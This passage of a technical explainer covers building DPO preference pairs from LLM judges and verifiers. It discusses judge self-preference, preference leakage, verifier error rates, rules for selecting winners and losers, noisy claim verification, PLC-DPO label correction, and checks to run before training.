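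Confusion can't explain the largest effect that Ansari and colleagues found. A confused judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own at 1.7, while the other judges placed them at 4.7. The other judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers about seventh, so Qwen could produce its whole effect by ranking at random some of the time.

Judges probably prefer their own text because the writing is familiar, rather than because they recognise it as theirs. In Ansari and colleagues' study, showing judges the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task in which models make selections instead of writing text, and self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. Awuni and colleagues found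 that judges gave answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges gave that family's answers. Each judge's language model also assigned its own family's text about twice the probability per token, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

If all the candidates come from one model, a judge's preference for that model raises all their scores and mostly cancels within a pair. The preference does more harm when the candidates come from several models, or when the judge also wrote the reference answer.

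The same preference can then distort the final test. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of Mistral 7B, one on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Gemini 1.5's, and had both teachers compare the two students. The teachers' win rates for their own students exceeded the average of both teachers' win rates for the same student by 23.6% of that average. The excess was only 5.2% when the students learned through DPO from pairs the teachers had labelled, so a judge's labels seem to pass on less of its style than its answers do. A judge from the same model series as the teacher still showed an excess of 8.9%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so asking them to ignore authorship is unlikely to help. A judge from a different family is safer for the final test.

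### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, for example when a test suite misses a bug, or reject a right one because of its format. How much this matters depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and a developer pairs accepted answers with rejected ones:

| Model's success rate | Winners that are wrong | Losers that are right | Pairs that are reversed |
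|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 49% | 0.3% |

Half of the winners on hard prompts are wrong, because the verifier has so many wrong answers to accept by mistake, and half of the losers on easy prompts are right. This is another reason to be wary of pairs from prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. Fully reversed pairs are rare because the verifier has to misjudge both answers. Most of the damage comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong or both are right, so the preference between them is arbitrary.

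Verifiers also become harder to test as the model improves. Cieślak and Łubiński study tasks with two conditions, such as using the right format and getting the right answer. A common test measures how often a verifier scores a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half. A perfect format check ranks successes above badly formatted failures but ties them with well-formatted wrong answers. If q is the share of failures with the right format, its result is

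(1 − q) · 1 + q · 0.5 = 1 − q/2

On GSM8K, the result for a perfect format check fell from 0.92 to 0.52 as the model learned the format during training, although the check was as good as before. Retraining a verifier because of such a fall can make the verifier worse. In a separate experiment, a verifier became worse at catching violations of its own condition after it was retrained on the improved model's outputs with overall success as the label. Adding older outputs that included such violations, and labelling that condition directly, prevented this. Each check therefore needs its own test set, with enough failures of the kind it should catch.

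### A score that picks good answers can build poor pairs

Developers often test a score by whether it picks the best of several answers. A pair also needs a loser, and that test doesn't measure how well the score chooses one. In the six-candidate example, two rules might both pick A as the best answer, while one makes D the loser and the other makes F the loser. Both rules would do equally well on the test, but the model would learn different things from their pairs.

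Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on the engine-design task, where a design must be feasible and have the right mass. A learned critic scored the two qualities separately. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 4,000 pairs from each of several rules, with three runs per rule. "Feasibility first" ranks designs by mass only after they pass a feasibility threshold. The other rules add the two scores, with different weights on feasibility. The gaps below show how much better the winners were than the losers on each quality, and the last column shows how often the best design picked from 16 samples met the whole target:

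| Rule | Feasibility gap | Mass gap | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility first | 0.48 | 0.63 | 75.8% |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.64 | 0.11 | 59.6% |
| Sum, feasibility weight 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 57.1% |
| Sum, feasibility weight 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 77.0% |

The weight of 0.005 was the best for picking single designs on validation data, but it produced the worst of the four sets of pairs. Its winners and losers barely differed in feasibility, so the model could learn little about feasibility from them. With equal weights, winners and losers differed in feasibility but barely in the other quality. The weight of 0.1 produced clear differences in both qualities and matched the feasibility-first rule, although the two rules shared only 15% of their pairs.

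But balanced gaps don't guarantee good pairs. In a preregistered test on programs that process heart recordings, Cieślak and Łubiński chose a weight by a similar balance rule. A Phi model trained on the resulting pairs succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% for feasibility first. In this test, the weight tuned for picking answers reached 71.9%, and it shared 80% of its pairs with feasibility first. Results for two other models are not very informative, because their feasibility-first versions did no better than one fixed program used regardless of the requirements.

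If a rule that builds good pairs is available, using it directly is safer than imitating it with a weighted score. Otherwise, a developer should measure the gap between winners and losers on each quality separately, because the two can score equally on one quality even when the total gap is large.

### Good pairs from a noisy verifier

A verifier can still be useful when its individual labels are unreliable, if a developer adds up many labels. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) used a verifier to compare each claim in summaries of hospital stays with the patient's records. When it confidently flagged a claim as contradicted, it was right only 29% of the time, and it caught only 18% of contradicted claims.

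They sampled eight summaries per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and scored each one on all its claims together. Supported claims raised the score, while contradicted claims, repetition and boilerplate lowered it. They kept a pair only if the scores differed clearly, the numbers of claims differed by at most six, the winner had few flagged claims and the loser had at least one. In the resulting 1,513 pairs, the verifier marked an average of 0.5 claims as contradicted in the winners and 4.8 in the losers.

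To find out which parts mattered, they built other sets from the same prompts and candidates and trained three models on each. For the random pairs, they drew two candidates and picked the winner by chance. The table gives the share of claims in the trained models' summaries that each checker marked as contradicted:

| Pairs | Verifier's gap in contradicted claims | Contradicted, same verifier | Contradicted, GPT-4o | Repetition |
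|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 4.28 | 1.3% | 7.4% | 0.018 |
| Random pairs | 0.08 | 10.3% | 10.2% | 0.084 |
| No limits on flagged claims | 4.30 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 0.008 |
| No controls on length or repetition | 4.75 | 1.6% | 8.6% | 0.090 |

Before DPO, the rates were 10.7% as measured by the same verifier and 11.6% as measured by GPT-4o. Training on random pairs barely improved these rates, so most of the gain came from the choice of winners and losers. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, even pairs with wrong answers as winners and right answers as losers produced much of the gain.

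The pairs with the largest verifier gap did not produce the best model. Without the controls, winners averaged 1.6 fewer claims than losers, so a summary could win partly by including less. The limits on flagged claims made little difference according to GPT-4o.

The verifier that built the pairs also overstated the improvement. For Liu and colleagues' main model, it measured a fall from 10.7% to 1.9%, while GPT-4o measured one from 11.6% to 6.4%. The improvement was still real, since two researchers who compared summaries without knowing which model wrote them preferred the trained model's factual accuracy 56 times and the original's 18 times, with 26 ties or other responses.

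### Correcting labels during training

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, leave doubtful pairs in the dataset and adjust their effect as the model trains. For each pair, their method estimates whether the label is right, reversed or a tie, using the implicit reward margin m as evidence. It turns m into a standard score, z, by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The three possibilities then get weights proportional to

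right: a · e^(z/τ)

reversed: b · e^(−z/τ)

tie: c · e^(−|z|/τ′)

The starting weights are a, b and c, and τ and τ′ control how strongly the evidence counts. The method scales the weights to sum to one, then uses them to mix three losses: the DPO loss −log σ(m), the reversed loss −log σ(−m), and a tie loss log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero.

With equal starting weights and τ = τ′ = 1, a pair with z = 1 gets a weight of 79% for being right and 11% each for being reversed or a tie. At z = −2, the weight for being reversed is 96%. Training begins with plain DPO because margins carry little information early on. Later, the correction is strongest when one possibility has much more weight than the others.

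In the test most relevant to tied scores, the researchers replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had exactly equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate against plain DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%. RE-PO, a rival method that estimates whether labels are right or reversed but has no tie option, reached 51.6% with 30%.

The tie option may not explain most of that lead. In a separate ablation on ordinary data, removing the tie option lowered the average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversed option lowered it to 51.6%. On pairs with several human labels, the average tie weight was 0.08 when people agreed and only 0.10 when most of them called a tie.

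PLC-DPO also performed well with reversed labels. With 30% of labels swapped, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels, while the next-best method won 56.9%. This test had only 80 questions, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

The weights are a poor measure of how many labels are wrong. The method subtracts the average margin, so about half the pairs have a negative z even if every label is right, and it treats a negative z as evidence of a reversed label. When Cho and colleagues swapped 5% of labels, the reversed option got 26.5% of the total weight, though the original data also contained some errors. They warn against using the weights to audit the dataset.

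The method probably can't correct a consistent bias either. If the judge always prefers longer answers, the model learns to prefer them too, and its margins then agree with the biased labels.

### Checks before training

The failures above suggest seven checks, most of which need no training:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | Chance is choosing many of the winners | Whether the untied scores are right |
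| Agreement with trusted labels within each prompt | The judge separates easy prompts from hard ones but not good answers from bad | Rare, large mistakes that a small sample misses |
| Share of pairs in which a wrong answer beats a right one | The judge rewards fluent mistakes | Bad reasoning behind right answers, and the verifier's own errors |
| Length of winners relative to losers | A preference for long or short answers | Formatting and tone, or whether the longer answer deserved to win |
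| Pairs per prompt | A few prompts, or one bad score, dominate the data | Whether the pairs are correct |
| Share of winners from each source | The model could learn to imitate one source's style | Biases among answers from the same source |
| Random-pair control | DPO helps regardless of the labels | Biases that the judge shares with the final test |

The developer should run these checks on the finished pairs as well as the candidates, because selection changes the error rate. Labelling a separate sample of the pairs with the widest score gaps also helps, because rare, large mistakes collect there. If 10% of labels are wrong, a sample of 200 pairs measures that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Even if a sample of 100 pairs contains no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

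A developer with a verifier should count wrong winners and right losers separately, because counting only the pairs in which a wrong answer beats a right one can miss a serious problem. In the six-candidate example, best-against-worst pairing never produces such a pair, because the loser is always F, which is wrong. But one time in three the winner is D, which is also wrong.

The most useful check for length bias is how often the winner is the longer answer, compared with how often it is longer when a verifier or people choose the winners. A similar count of headings and lists would reveal the bias towards markdown. Each source's share of the losers matters as much as its share of the winners. If GPT-4o wrote 40% of the winners and none of the losers, its style predicts the label, which it wouldn't if GPT-4o had also written 40% of the losers.

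The random-pair control, built from the same prompts and candidates, gives a baseline for the other statistics. A small training run on each set of pairs then shows whether the judge's choices add anything. If the two models improve equally, the judge's labels contribute little on that test. If the model trained on the judge's pairs improves more, the result is convincing only if people, a verifier or a judge from an unrelated model family evaluated both models.
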